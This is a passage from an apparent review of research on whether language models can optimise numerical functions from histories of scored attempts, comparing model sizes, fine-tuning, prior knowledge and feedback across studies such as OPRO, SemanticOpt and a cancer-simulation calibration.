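Demir and colleagues then plotted one steel run by Gemma next to one by Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation first sampled widely and later concentrated its picks. Gemma narrowed its search earlier but still made occasional distant picks. The researchers conclude that the model's choices don't resemble a regular Bayesian policy. A single plotted run is limited evidence. The models also had to choose from a list, so they couldn't take steps of any length.

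No study appears to have measured the angle between a language model's proposed steps and the true gradient or Newton step. Nie and colleagues and Redko and colleagues judged direction only by looking at plotted paths.

The spring problems would be a good place to start, because researchers know the hidden k and b and can calculate both steps exactly. With 20 times spread evenly from 0 to 1, the squared loss is

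0.342(k − k*)² + (k − k*)(b − b*) + (b − b*)²

where k* and b* are the hidden values. Suppose the best point so far has k too high by 1 and b too low by 0.4. The gradient is about (0.28, 0.2), so a gradient-like step lowers both parameters. It moves b further from its true value, because lowering b brings the whole line down and partly makes up for the excessive slope. The Newton step is (−1, +0.4), which lowers k and raises b. The angle between the two directions is about 57 degrees, so the average angle over many such histories would show which rule the proposals follow more closely, or whether they follow neither.

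Researchers would also have to allow for proposals that serve as measurements. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote that it would try a nearby point to estimate the gradient better, as a finite-difference method does. Such a point may lie in any direction, even uphill, and the downhill step comes only after the model receives its value. Measuring the angle one proposal at a time could therefore make a gradient method look random. The comparison should also cover the net movement over several proposals.

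## Do larger models or extra training make better use of the history?

A larger language model does not reliably make better use of scored attempts than a smaller one, since each did better in some comparisons. Training on records of good optimisation runs has had a clearer effect than model size.

GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 in Nie and colleagues' test is weak evidence about the effect of size, because OpenAI has not disclosed how big either model is and the two also differ in their training data and in how they were trained to follow instructions. Redko and colleagues' three models have known sizes but come from two companies. Comparisons within one family are better evidence because a developer usually trains the members of a family in similar ways, though developers sometimes train small models on the output of large ones. Kaneko and Baldwin made such a comparison and found that larger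 models' probabilities followed the scores more closely, but they measured this on outputs already in the prompt.

### OPRO with small models

*Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) repeated OPRO's search for instructions that raise accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It tested Mistral 7B, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and Google's Gemini-Pro, whose size is undisclosed. Each search ran for 100 rounds, and a second copy of the same model scored each proposed instruction by using it to answer 3.5% of the training problems.

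The researchers compared the instruction OPRO found with the standard prompt "Let's think step by step", used alone or with two worked examples. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

| Model | Standard prompt | With two examples | OPRO | OPRO's change from standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.3% | 24.9% | 29.8% | +5.6 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.8% | 37.2% | 31.2% | −1.5 points |
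| Llama 2 70B | 39.4% | 48.7% | 28.0% | −11.4 points |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 38.1% | 32.1% | −5.4 points |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3% | 69.7% | 76.9% | +5.6 points |

Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr conclude that small models, including the 70B one by their count, reason too poorly to optimise their own prompts. Gemini-Pro's result fits that explanation, but among the Llama models the smallest gained and the largest lost the most. The smallest and largest Llama models ended up with the same instruction, "The correlation is present", which has no obvious connection to school mathematics.

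The cause is hard to determine because the model that follows the instructions changes along with the model that writes them. The scores also come from only about 258 problems, so each has a standard error of nearly three points, and the top score among hundreds of proposals is partly due to luck. The wording of OPRO's own prompt mattered even more. Across four wordings, the 13B model's final accuracy ranged from 10.4% to 31.2%, and the table shows the best of the four.

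The researchers separated the two roles once, by having Gemini-Pro score the instructions that the 13B model wrote. They report a 5% gain in accuracy and fault the 13B model in both roles, because it had scored the instructions poorly and also made little use of better scores.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization as the Scale of LLMs* (2025) tested three prompt optimisation methods on DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash and found only limited improvements, which got smaller as models grew. This is probably because a strong model already does well with a plain prompt, so optimising the prompt helps less. The size of the gain is therefore a poor measure of how well a model uses its history.

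Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr also tried OPRO's line-fitting problem on the 13B model. In the reply they print, the model wrote that it had tried gradient descent without success and asked the user for a better pair. A reply like this fails because it contains no proposed pair, so there is no update to check for use of slope or curvature.

### Numerical problems where smaller models did better

Small models did well when the task was simpler. In *Large Language Models As Evolution Strategies*, Lange, Tian and Tang (2024) tested models from the PaLM 2 and Llama 2 families and from OpenAI on four standard functions, mostly with three or five variables. Their program, EvoLLM, divided each axis into numbered steps, so that every coordinate was a whole number. The prompt listed only recent points and their scores, sorted from worst to best, followed by a better target score. The model added one more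 point to the list, and the program generated a batch of new candidates around it.

EvoLLM generally beat random search and simple hill climbing. Within the PaLM 2 and Llama 2 families, the largest models tended to do worse than the smallest, and GPT-4 did about as well as the small ones.

One possible reason is that continuing a sorted list takes little reasoning. Shuffling the list made the results much worse, so the models relied heavily on its order. Also, when the program could not read a model's answer, it sampled around the best point so far, which is a sensible greedy step. This fallback would have helped a model more if it often broke the format.

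The way the program wrote numbers affected the results even with the same model. On a round bowl, dividing each axis into more steps helped up to 1,000 steps, but 10,000 did worse. Lange and colleagues attribute the drop to tokenisation, since many models read a number up to about 1,000 as one token and split larger ones. With ordinary decimals in a text prompt, the same model kept making jumps too large to close in on the minimum.

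In another experiment, relevant to Newton's method, they split the variables of ten-variable functions into blocks and sent a separate prompt for each block. On the Rosenbrock function, each variable interacts with its neighbours, so splitting ten variables into five pairs hides four of the nine interactions. A full Newton step needs the curvature terms for those interactions. Yet smaller blocks did not clearly worsen the results of either of the two models tested, which suggests that the models made little use of these terms even when both variables were in the same prompt.

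*Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used T5, an older language model, in a different role, to turn designs into vectors. Here too, the larger version did worse than the smaller one on most tasks. The researchers suspect that knowledge of language interferes with numerical work.

### Fifteen models on eight tasks

The April 2026 study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, which linked success to frequent small improvements, also allows comparisons between models in the same family. Each of its 15 models ran twice on each of eight tasks, producing ten candidates per generation for 30 generations. Together, the models produced about 72,000 candidates. All the models started from the same population on a given task.

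The candidates were routes, prompts, equations and bin-packing rules rather than lists of numbers. A small improvement might come from swapping two cities in a route or rewording a sentence in a prompt, so the study can't show whether a model follows a gradient.

The researchers first measured how well each model did without search by taking the best of 12 independent answers. The table compares this score with the best score after the search. Both are averaged over the tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

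| Model | Without search | After 30 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.1 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.5 | 69.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.7 | 70.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 42.8 | 81.6 |
| Mistral Large | 45.0 | 75.7 |

In both the Llama and Mistral families, each larger model performs better without search. After search, however, Llama 70B finished behind the 8B model, and Mistral Large finished behind the 24B model. These reversals could be chance, since there were only two runs per task, but they don't support the idea that the largest model is always the best optimiser.

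Across all 15 models, ability without search explained about 10% of the variation in final results. How often a run improved on its best result explained about 20%, and the two together explained 25%. Part of that 20% is to be expected, because a run that improves more often will usually end higher.

A more informative measure is the *local refinement rate*, the share of new candidates that beat the earlier solutions shown in their prompt. An analysis using ability without search and the size of the edits explained 20% of the variation in results, and adding the refinement rate raised this to 37%. Larger edits were associated with worse results, but not after the refinement rate was included. They seem to hurt mainly because they less often improve on the solutions shown.

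Steady refinement works partly because the program shows the model only the best earlier solutions. A slightly better candidate can soon become the starting point for the next one, while a very different candidate usually scores too low to be used again. Novel candidates made improvements more likely only while the population stayed concentrated in one region.

To test refinement more directly, the researchers had a weaker refiner produce a growing share of the candidates in a stronger refiner's run. The models in each pair, such as Mistral 7B and 24B on the 60-city routes, had similar ability without search. As the weaker model's share grew, results worsened steadily on the routes and on bin packing, and less consistently on prompts for summarising text. This is better evidence than the correlations, but the researchers acknowledge that swapping models changes more than the refinement rate.

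Mistral 24B had the highest average of all 15 models, ahead of GPT-4o, and no cheaper model in the study achieved a larger gain. Its lead depended heavily on bin packing, where it scored 92.0 and the next best model scored 81.1. On the routes it scored 75.0, behind Gemini 1.5 Pro at 89.0. A cheaper model can therefore win if it refines reliably on the task at hand, but its price and first answers don't show whether it will. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had the best average after one generation but finished fifth.

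### What exactly might improve with size

A larger model could propose better points without being better at search. It might follow the answer format more often, read long lists of numbers more accurately, make fewer arithmetic mistakes or recognise the test function. Researchers could test these abilities separately using short histories like the three-point one used earlier (values of 10, 5 and 2 at x = 0, 1 and 2).

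| Ability | A test that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Following the format | Ask for any new number in the required form |
| Reading the history | Ask which x gave 5, then repeat with 50 points listed |
| Arithmetic | Ask for (2 − 5)/(2 − 1) |
| Knowing the function | Move the minimum somewhere unusual and compare the results |
| Choosing the next point | Supply the slope and curvature at x = 2 and ask for a proposal |

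If a model passed the first three tests but still proposed 2.1, its difficulty would be in choosing the point. A larger model that was better only at reading the history would outperform smaller models on long histories but not on short ones.

Existing experiments only partly separate these abilities. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran an OPRO-style search on four standard functions in *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization*. GPT-5-mini's relative improvement fell from 0.896 with two variables to 0.516 with ten, while CMA-ES stayed above 0.98 with ten. The language models stalled early even on a round, bowl-shaped function, which has no false minima. The researchers attribute the poor results to long histories and the difficulty of precise numerical work, but choosing a direction also gets harder with more variables.

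*BBOWP-Bench* (2026) asks models to pick an optimisation algorithm, which then chooses the points. This removes most of the need for the models to read numbers. With 100 evaluations per problem, it found no significant difference between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2, or between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The clearest evidence about choosing points comes from *Code-to-Harness* (2026), in which Wu, Ren and colleagues gave three Gemini models 20 evaluations to minimise random quadratic functions of eight variables. They tested each model with and without a 197-word search strategy in the prompt. The table shows the average gap between the best value found and the true minimum over ten problems, with 95% confidence intervals.

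| Gemini model | Without the strategy | With the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 85.9 ± 18.1 | 56.3 ± 32.9 |
| Flash | 64.2 ± 30.2 | 32.9 ± 16.4 |
| Pro | 77.5 ± 26.4 | 21.4 ± 6.9 |

Random search left a gap of 79.4. Without the strategy, none of the models did clearly better than that, and the more capable ones had no consistent advantage. With the strategy, the results improved in order of capability. The intervals overlap, so the order is only suggestive, but a separate study with 30 problems confirmed the gains for Flash and Flash-Lite. The models could evidently search better than they did by default.

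The strategy came from an AI agent that wrote optimisation programs, tested them on similar quadratics and summarised what it had learned. Its best program minimised the function one variable at a time. On a quadratic, three points along a line are enough to find the minimum on that line exactly, which amounts to a Newton step in one variable. The current point can be one of the three, so a pass through eight variables takes 16 new evaluations, which fits the budget. Fitting a full quadratic in eight variables would require 45 points.

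The written strategy is a looser instruction to make a few small changes near the best point, see how each input affects the value, and then jump to where the model predicts an improvement. This is close to using finite differences. A hand-written list of tips worked about as well for Flash, but it made Flash-Lite much worse, with an average gap of 142.4. The weaker model may not have been able to follow some of the advice.

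### Training a model to optimise

Lange and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest PaLM 2 model on runs of a hill-climbing program. The tuned model beat both its untuned version and the program in nearly every test, though the gains were small. The training runs used the Sphere and Rosenbrock functions, and Sphere was also one of the test functions, so only some of the tests involved a new kind of problem.

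Other projects train one part of the skill of learning from a history. *Relation Reasoning with LLMs in Expensive Optimization* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5 to judge which of two points is better, given labelled comparisons in the prompt. An evolutionary algorithm generates the candidates, and the model's judgements help select among them. *Training Diffusion Language Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2026) trains models to generate the candidate designs.

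The most direct test of training is *SemanticOpt* (Meindl, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B on more than 100,000 runs of HEBO, a strong Bayesian optimiser. For each training function, the researchers ran three versions of HEBO and kept the best run. The model learned to output the next point, its predicted value and the uncertainty of that prediction. About half the training data also described the problem in words.

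The tests covered nine groups of problems, including aircraft wing sections, cookie recipes and neural network settings. A score of 1 means the model found the optimum, and 0 means it did no better than a typical random point. After 25 evaluations, the average scores were 0.904 for SemanticOpt, 0.822 for the untuned Qwen model, 0.889 for GPT-5.4 and 0.872 for the best version of HEBO. Training closed almost half of the gap between the untuned model's score and a perfect score.

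About 90% of the gain came from wing sections, gas processing and robot control. The score on wing sections alone rose from 0.462 to 0.797. On chemical reactions and neural network design, where every choice is a category rather than a number, the tuned model did slightly worse than the untuned one. The surrounding program also helped the tuned model somewhat, by drawing two proposals at each step and keeping the one with the higher expected improvement. The untuned model gave only one proposal per step, because it often repeated points or left the allowed range when asked for more. The second proposal made little difference on wing sections but helped considerably on gas processing.

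The prompts described the problems, so a model could score well just by making a good opening guess. To test for this, Meindl and colleagues started SemanticOpt from GPT-5.4's first five points on problems where GPT-5.4 had scored higher. SemanticOpt then finished ahead, so its training had improved the search after the opening. On neural network settings, it matched the best version of HEBO from the same start. On the two problem groups where they tried runs of up to 100 evaluations, the untuned model levelled off while the tuned one kept improving.

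The researchers also fine-tuned a 9B version of Qwen 3.5. On a paint-mixing problem, the 27B model did better, partly because the 9B model's opening guesses got much worse after training. The researchers suggest that the smaller model had less capacity to keep its general knowledge while learning to optimise. If so, part of the larger model's advantage came from retaining knowledge about paint.

SemanticOpt answers without written reasoning, but its predictions give some evidence of what it learns from the history. Meindl and colleagues fitted HEBO's three statistical models to the same tried points and compared their predictions with SemanticOpt's at each point it chose next. SemanticOpt's average error was the lowest or second lowest of the four. It also had the verbal descriptions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the numbers, but training appears to have taught it to do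 something close to fitting a model of the function as it processes the history.

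## How much comes from the history, and how much from what the model already knows?

Qwen3.6 27B, a mid-sized open model, can tune a simulation with ten parameters in far fewer runs than a standard optimiser if it gets more than a single score from each run. *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues, July 2026) showed this with a simulation of anal cancer. The ten parameters were the yearly probabilities that a precancerous lesion disappears, one for each five-year age group from 30–34 to 75–79. The goal was to match published cancer rates in the eight age groups from 40–44 upwards.

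Qwen made 15 proposals after one starting guess, so each calibration took 16 runs of the simulator. BAxUS, a version of Bayesian optimisation for many variables, used 110. Over ten calibrations, Qwen's median error was about 27 times lower than BAxUS's. With an added constraint that the probability must never rise with age, the two methods had similar median errors, 1.56 × 10⁻⁹ for Qwen and 1.33 × 10⁻⁹ for BAxUS.

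The 27-fold difference may be inflated. BAxUS reached an error of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ with or without the constraint, so removing the constraint didn't help it. This may be because it starts by varying a few combinations of parameters and adds more only later. The tie may have occurred because the constraint limits how low the error can go. In a published run without the constraint, Qwen settled on 0.287 for ages 40–44 and 0.321 for ages 45–49, a rise that the constraint forbids. In a published run with it, the 40–44 group alone accounted for almost three quarters of the remaining error.

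### What Qwen received besides the score

BAxUS received only the total squared error of each run. Qwen also received the signed error for every age group, which is directional feedback in Nie and colleagues' sense. The prompt explained what each parameter meant and included an instruction to lower whatever was raising the estimate for an overestimated group. It also contained Qwen's earlier summary of the simulator's source code, which stated that raising the probability lowers the cancer rate.

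The total scores alone could not have supported a Newton-style step, because a full quadratic in ten variables has 66 coefficients and 16 runs give only 16 totals. But each run also gave a signed error for each of eight age groups, or 128 numbers in all. A linear model of one group's cancer rate has 11 coefficients, so 11 well-placed runs are enough to fit a separate model for each group.

Signed errors also turn the task from minimising a function into solving equations, where Newton's method needs only slopes. Two tried points give a rough slope for each group. In one published run, Qwen started with all ten probabilities at 0.4, which made the cancer rates about 23 to 24% too low, and then tried 0.25 everywhere. The secant method draws a straight line through each group's two errors to estimate where the error should reach zero. The table compares these estimates with what Qwen tried next.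 The estimates assume a starting error of −23.5% and treat each group separately.

| Age group | Error at 0.25 | Secant estimate | Qwen's next proposal | Error there | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–44 | +9.6% | 0.294 | 0.290 | −0.5% | 0.287 |
| 45–49 | +19.5% | 0.318 | 0.300 | +3.7% | 0.321 |
| 75–79 | +17.3% | 0.314 | 0.330 | −7.5% | 0.299 |

Averaged over the eight age groups, Qwen's proposal was 0.310 and the secant estimate 0.313, so the overall size of the step was about right, but the changes were wrongly distributed across ages. Qwen raised the probabilities most for the oldest groups. Its stated reason was their greater sensitivity, which the code summary had mentioned. Greater sensitivity calls for smaller changes, and the oldest group went from 17.3% too high to 7.5% too low before later proposals corrected this.

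The direction of the first move therefore came from knowledge of the simulator, but the later accuracy must have come from feedback. The total error fell from 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ after the first proposal to 4.9 × 10⁻¹¹ at the end, with final values such as 0.3210 and 0.2874. Qwen could not have gotten those digits from anything it had read about cancer. This is good evidence that a language model can infer something from its history when the history includes the direction of each output's error.

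Gómez-Guillén and colleagues did not test how much each kind of information contributed, since no run left out the parameter meanings, the code summary or the signed errors. A fairer comparison would also have given the competing method the eight errors. With the same budget as Qwen, a least-squares solver could use 11 runs to estimate every slope by finite differences and still have five left for steps. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the saving is due to the language model and how much to the richer feedback.

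### Familiar settings and a single score

A model can also have prior knowledge of a problem but get no directional feedback. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (March 2026). They used autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's project in which an AI agent improves the training code of a small language model. They chose 14 settings to tune, such as the number of layers and several learning rates. Each trial trained the small model for five minutes and measured how many bits it needed per byte of new text, so lower scores are better.

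The prompts named the settings and the hardware and listed earlier trials, including those that ran out of memory and crashed. Every method had 24 hours of training time, was repeated three times, and started from Karpathy's settings, which scored about 0.991. TPE, in the table, is a form of Bayesian optimisation that models which settings tend to score well and which tend to score badly.

| Method | Best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
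|---|---|---|
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, choosing settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, editing the code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, editing the code | 0.9770 | 5% |

When it could only choose settings, Qwen barely improved on the starting point in about 290 trials and did worse than random search. Its average move was a tenth as long as CMA-ES's, an extreme case of the greedy search seen on unknown functions. Karpathy's settings probably already reflected most of what a model would know about training such a network, so further progress had to come from the scores. The two studies differed in more than feedback, because Qwen answered without written reasoning here but could reason in the cancer calibration.

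Editing the code worked better, perhaps because it gave the models more ways to apply what they knew. With Opus 4.6, it came close to TPE.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models struggle to keep track of a search. Part of their evidence is that two versions of LLAMBO, a method in which a language model predicts the scores of candidate settings, crashed in 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random search. Only the 48% rate suggests that the model had not learned which settings use too much memory, because in the other version the model made its predictions without information about failed trials. The settings-only agent's 1% crash rate isn't evidence of good tracking, because that agent hardly left its safe starting point.

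### Showing the model an optimiser's state

*Centaur*, a method from the same study, combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes a point in every trial. In 30% of trials, the program shows the language model that proposal, the optimiser's internal state (the centre, step size and covariance matrix of its Gaussian distribution), the five best trials and the latest 20. The model can then replace the proposal, and Qwen3.5 27B always did. CMA-ES updates its state from the result, whether the point came from it or from the language model.

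Centaur scored 0.9763 with Qwen3.5 27B, 0.9766 with Qwen3.5 0.8B, and 0.9739 with Opus 4.6. CMA-ES alone scored worse, at 0.9785, but its three runs ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829. With Qwen, the gain was about one standard error and came mostly from avoiding a bad run. The gain with Opus was about twice as large.

No run used the same alternation while hiding the state, so the experiment doesn't show whether the state helped by supplying what the text history could not, a compact record of where the search stood and which directions looked promising. The tiny Qwen model also did as well as the larger one, which would be surprising if the benefit depended on reading a covariance matrix with 14 settings carefully.

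When Qwen3.5 27B's share of the trials rose from 10% to 50%, scores stayed between 0.9746 and 0.9763. At 80%, the score was 0.9902, almost the same as Qwen's 0.9904 without CMA-ES. So reading the CMA-ES state in most trials didn't enable Qwen to run the search itself, though at that share the state reflected mostly Qwen's own trials and may have contained less useful information. The better scores seem to have depended on a numerical method keeping track of the search and making a good share of the proposals.

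The language model's contribution looks more like prior knowledge. In one trial that set a new best score, CMA-ES had proposed a batch size of 61, and the model changed it to 64, a power of two that suits the hardware. It also chose a memory-saving attention pattern. In the run the researchers examined, the model produced 32% of the trials and 25% of the improvements, so its proposals were no more likely to improve the score than those of CMA-ES, but they may have included changes that CMA-ES was unlikely to find.

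### Removing the history

Removing the history is a direct way to measure what it contributes. *OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the same agent with and without records of its earlier solutions on 20 machine-learning contests and ten combinatorial problems, including the travelling salesman problem. The table adds up the results for nine models on the contests and eight on the combinatorial problems.

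| Steps | Contests where history helped | Combinatorial problems where history helped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 114 of 180 | 50 of 80 |
| 10 | 122 of 180 | 50 of 80 |
| 20 | 126 of 180 | 48 of 80 |

The benefit grew with the length of the history on the contests, as it should if the models learned from it, but not on the combinatorial problems. On those problems, a model told about one faulty link in a route often wrote a new route instead of repairing the old one.

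The benefit was also fragile. When the researchers repeated the contests with three of the models at three other temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's output is), history helped in only 93 of 180 comparisons, just over half.

Some of the history's benefit came from error messages rather than from scores. After five steps on the combinatorial problems, OpenAI's o3-mini had failed to produce a valid solution in 40% of cases without the history and in none with it. A model can use an error message to fix a mistake without learning anything about which valid solutions score better.

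### Choosing what to show

More history is not always better. In *Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2026) varied what they showed GPT-4o-mini while it helped choose a machine-learning algorithm and its settings. Their system selects past changes that started from similar settings or led to good scores, and shows them with the sequence of changes that led to the current settings. The researchers ranked six versions on each of ten datasets.

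| Past trials in the prompt | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Selected trials and the path | 1.80 |
| Selected trials only | 2.30 |
| The 20 best trials | 2.80 |
| All trials of the same algorithm | 3.60 |
| The path only | 4.30 |
| None | 5.40 |

The language model did worst without a history, so it was not relying on prior knowledge alone. But it did worse when shown every trial than when shown a selection, even though the full list includes everything in the selection. A statistical model chose the selection by measuring how similar the trials' settings were, so some of the interpretation of the history happened outside the language model.

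Xu and colleagues suggest that the path helps the model relate changes in settings to changes in score, "analogous to a coarse, history-based gradient signal". Adding the path to the selected trials improved the rank from 2.30 to 1.80. But the path alone ranked second to last, even though it shows the sequence of changes and scores from which a model could estimate a slope. The researchers also mention that the gain could come from not repeating failed changes.

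A related experiment fits the view that prior knowledge matters most at the start. The system led for about the first 70 trials when only the language model made proposals, and after about 110 trials when only Bayesian optimisation did. The language model chose better starting points, but Bayesian optimisation gained more from accumulated results.

*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, September 2026) describes ARBO, a system that lets the agent decide what to look up. ARBO writes reward functions, the formulas that score a robot or other controller during training. Testing each formula requires training a new controller, which took an average of 9 minutes to over 2 hours, depending on the task. The agent can search files containing its own notes and every earlier formula with its score, training curves and error messages.

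Seven reduced versions of ARBO lost an average of 29.6% of the full version's gain across four tasks, ranging from 6.0% on traffic signals to 57.7% on a power grid. This average doesn't measure the history's value, because only four of the seven versions restricted the history. The other three changed the timing of the agent's exploration or replaced the whole framework with an ordinary coding agent. On all four tasks, removing the stored results reduced the gain more than removing the agent's notes did. Having a separate program choose the records also reduced the gain, though usually by less than removing them.

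This is compatible with the finding that a selection beats the full history, though the two seem to conflict. GPT-4o-mini received all its trials at once in the prompt, whereas ARBO's agent opened only the records it selected. To do this, ARBO read about 177,000 tokens per candidate, compared with about 4,000 for Eureka, a simpler method that works from the best recent candidate.

Besides points and values, each of these histories contained code, named settings, error messages or training curves. The experiments therefore show that models use the histories, but not that they estimate a slope from the scores.

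### When the first guess does most of the work

*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that the model relies on what it already knows. Li had Claude Opus 4.6 adjust machine-learning settings and kept each change only if it improved the validation score. When the task was to fine-tune a small language model to classify film reviews, the first round raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.5 percentage points in all three runs, and the second by only 0.3 to 0.5. About nine tenths of the gain therefore came before the agent had seen the result of any of its own changes.

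In another task, Opus tuned 16 settings of an image classifier. Two of three runs ended with the same 16 values, including a learning rate of 0.0015 and a weight decay of 0.015. One of them reached these values after training the classifier about four times. Even a linear model of 16 numerical settings has 17 coefficients, so four results could not have determined those values. They look like a standard recipe that Opus had learned before the task. The third run kept a different training algorithm and did slightly worse.

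However, Opus could read the training logs of the starting settings in the first round, and in the film-review task it noticed that the model had not finished learning. It also gets much the same logs in runs that start from the same settings, so similar reasoning about similar feedback could partly explain why those runs agreed. Asking for a first proposal without the logs would show how much the logs contributed.

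### Tests that would separate knowledge from inference

These results may show that a model starts from what it knows and uses feedback to make corrections, or that it works out from the feedback how the function behaves. Both can be true. Bayesian optimisation also starts with assumptions and revises them, and in the cancer calibration, the model used prior knowledge to choose the direction of its changes and feedback to choose their size. Experiments can measure how much the proposals depend on prior knowledge and how much on feedback.

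| Change to the experiment | Expected if knowledge dominates | Expected if inference dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the parameter names with x₁, x₂ and so on | Much worse results | Little difference |
| Move the best point to unusual values | Proposals stay near conventional values | Proposals move to the new best point |
| Test many first guesses instead of running a search | The best guess does as well as the search | The search does better |
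| Keep the names but reverse a parameter's effect | Proposals keep moving the wrong way | Proposals turn round after a few results |

The score-shuffling control discussed earlier is also one of these tests. Researchers have already tried some of the others on a small scale. Demir and colleagues removed the element names from a materials task, and Meindl and colleagues started their trained model from another model's opening points.

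Reversing an effect would be especially informative because prior knowledge and feedback would then favor opposite changes. In the cancer simulation, researchers could secretly run the simulator with 0.8 − p whenever the model proposes a probability p, and leave out the code summary. The starting value of 0.4 would give the same result as before, with cancer rates about 23% too low. Knowledge of the disease suggests lowering p, but in the reversed simulator that would lower the rates further. The best values would be about 0.5 instead of about 0.3. A model that learned from the first bad result would start raising p toward 0.5, and the number of runs it needed would measure how strongly it relied on prior knowledge.

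Researchers could run the same test twice, once with signed errors and once with only the total error. A single result with signed errors can show that the last move went the wrong way for a particular age group. With only the total, the model would have to work out from several runs which of its ten changes had made the error worse, which is much closer to estimating a gradient from a history of tried points.

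## What changes when a model can write out its calculations?

A model that can write before it answers doesn't have to do the whole calculation inside the network. Even in the three-point example, a Newton-style step takes several small calculations: two slopes, the curvature, the slope at the best point and a division. A model that may output only the next point must do all of this in the few forward passes that produce the answer. If it can write first, each pass can handle one small operation and later passes can read the earlier results from the text. A long answer allows thousands of passes.

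*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* proves that a one-layer transformer fitting a linear model to labelled examples can take many gradient steps, and nearly recover the true weights, if it writes out intermediate estimates first. If it answers directly, it can take only one step.

If a model writes out slopes and steps before proposing its next point, the result may show that it can apply an update rule, but not that a forward pass contains one. If the model instead writes a program to fit a parabola, an interpreter does the arithmetic, and the network only chooses the method and its inputs.

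*HyperThink* (2026) points out that a model in "non-thinking" mode can still work through a problem step by step in its answer. Turning off reasoning mode is therefore not enough to test implicit computation. Researchers also have to make the model output only the point, and check that it does.

### A reason for every step

In *SAS-Prompt*, Ben Amor, Graesser and colleagues (2025) used written analysis to improve a table-tennis robot. They began with a simpler demonstration, in which a language model minimised a hidden function of one variable. The model received a few tried points and was told to assume nothing about the function's form. Each turn, it gave a new x and a one-sentence explanation, then received the function's value at that point.

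Three of the printed turns show how the model's steps changed. At first it wrote that the values fell as x increased, so it kept moving right with a slightly larger step, to x = −4.5. After a large drop in the value, it made another big jump. By step 13 it had nearly equal values at −0.719 and −0.711, and it tried the midpoint, −0.715.

The first move uses the sign of a finite difference, so its direction is gradient-like. The model lengthens its step after a success, whereas gradient descent at a fixed rate takes longer steps only where the function is steeper. The last move happens to match a Newton-style step, because the lowest point of a parabola is midway between two points with equal values. But halving the interval would also lead to the midpoint, and the model didn't mention curvature.

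The model also wrote each x before its explanation, so the explanation could not have helped produce that number. It had already chosen −4.5, for example, when it wrote about a trend. Each explanation could influence later turns but only justified that turn's choice, so this run is closer to a series of direct answers than it looks.

Ben Amor and colleagues then compared Gemini 1.5 Pro with standard methods on the Ackley and Rastrigin functions, which have many local minima. They shifted both functions so that guessing the origin would not help. The table gives the values after 100 steps, averaged over 50 runs, where lower is better.

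| Method | Ackley, 2 variables | Rastrigin, 2 variables | Ackley, 8 variables | Rastrigin, 8 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 11.3 | 44.1 | 17.2 | 599 |
| Random search | 11.2 | 43.4 | 17.2 | 589 |
| Gradient descent | 9.5 | 24.4 | 15.6 | 505 |
| Adam (adaptive gradient descent) | 6.2 | 23.1 | 15.1 | 269 |
| Nelder–Mead (a simplex method) | 8.1 | 23.3 | 15.5 | 426 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.4 | 9.0 | 13.7 | 341 |

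Gemini had the best average on three of the four problems. Following the gradient closely is a handicap on these functions because it often leads into the nearest dip, and Gemini's lead over gradient descent suggests that it made larger moves than the local slope would call for. The comparison was also easy. Random search hardly improved on its starting points, even with two variables, which suggests that it sampled only close to them, and the researchers did not include CMA-ES or Bayesian optimisation. Gemini's values fell by 61% and 80% with two variables and by only 20% and 43% with eight, although the researchers describe it as particularly strong with more variables.

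### The table-tennis robot

In the robot task, the model wrote its analysis before proposing new values, so it could use the analysis to choose them. It set eight factors, labelled a to h, each of which scaled the speed of one actuator. Its prompt gave the size of the playing table, a goal in words and a record of earlier trials, with the positions of the paddle and ball at each moment and the place where the ball landed. The model had to summarise the trials in a table, pick the ones closest to the goal, analyse the effect of each factor and then propose new values.

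In one test, the ball landed in a narrow area on the left of the table in all 24 starting trials, and the goal was to hit as far right as possible. By the 14th iteration the robot reliably hit the far right. The model wrote that raising g consistently moved the ball to the right, and that h had a similar but less consistent effect. Ben Amor and colleagues call this kind of analysis a "textual gradient". It gives the sign of a slope but not its size. The model had slightly lowered g at the first iteration, so its later analysis is consistent with having learned from the new trials.

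The researchers also ran 20 simulated experiments for each of three targets. After 30 iterations, the average distance from the target had fallen from 0.68 to 0.23 metres, from 1.04 to 0.27 and from 1.28 to 0.34. The starting figures are averages over all the initial trials, so the improvement over the best initial trial was smaller. No other method received the same information, which was rich because a landing position shows which way the ball missed, much as the signed errors did in the cancer calibration.

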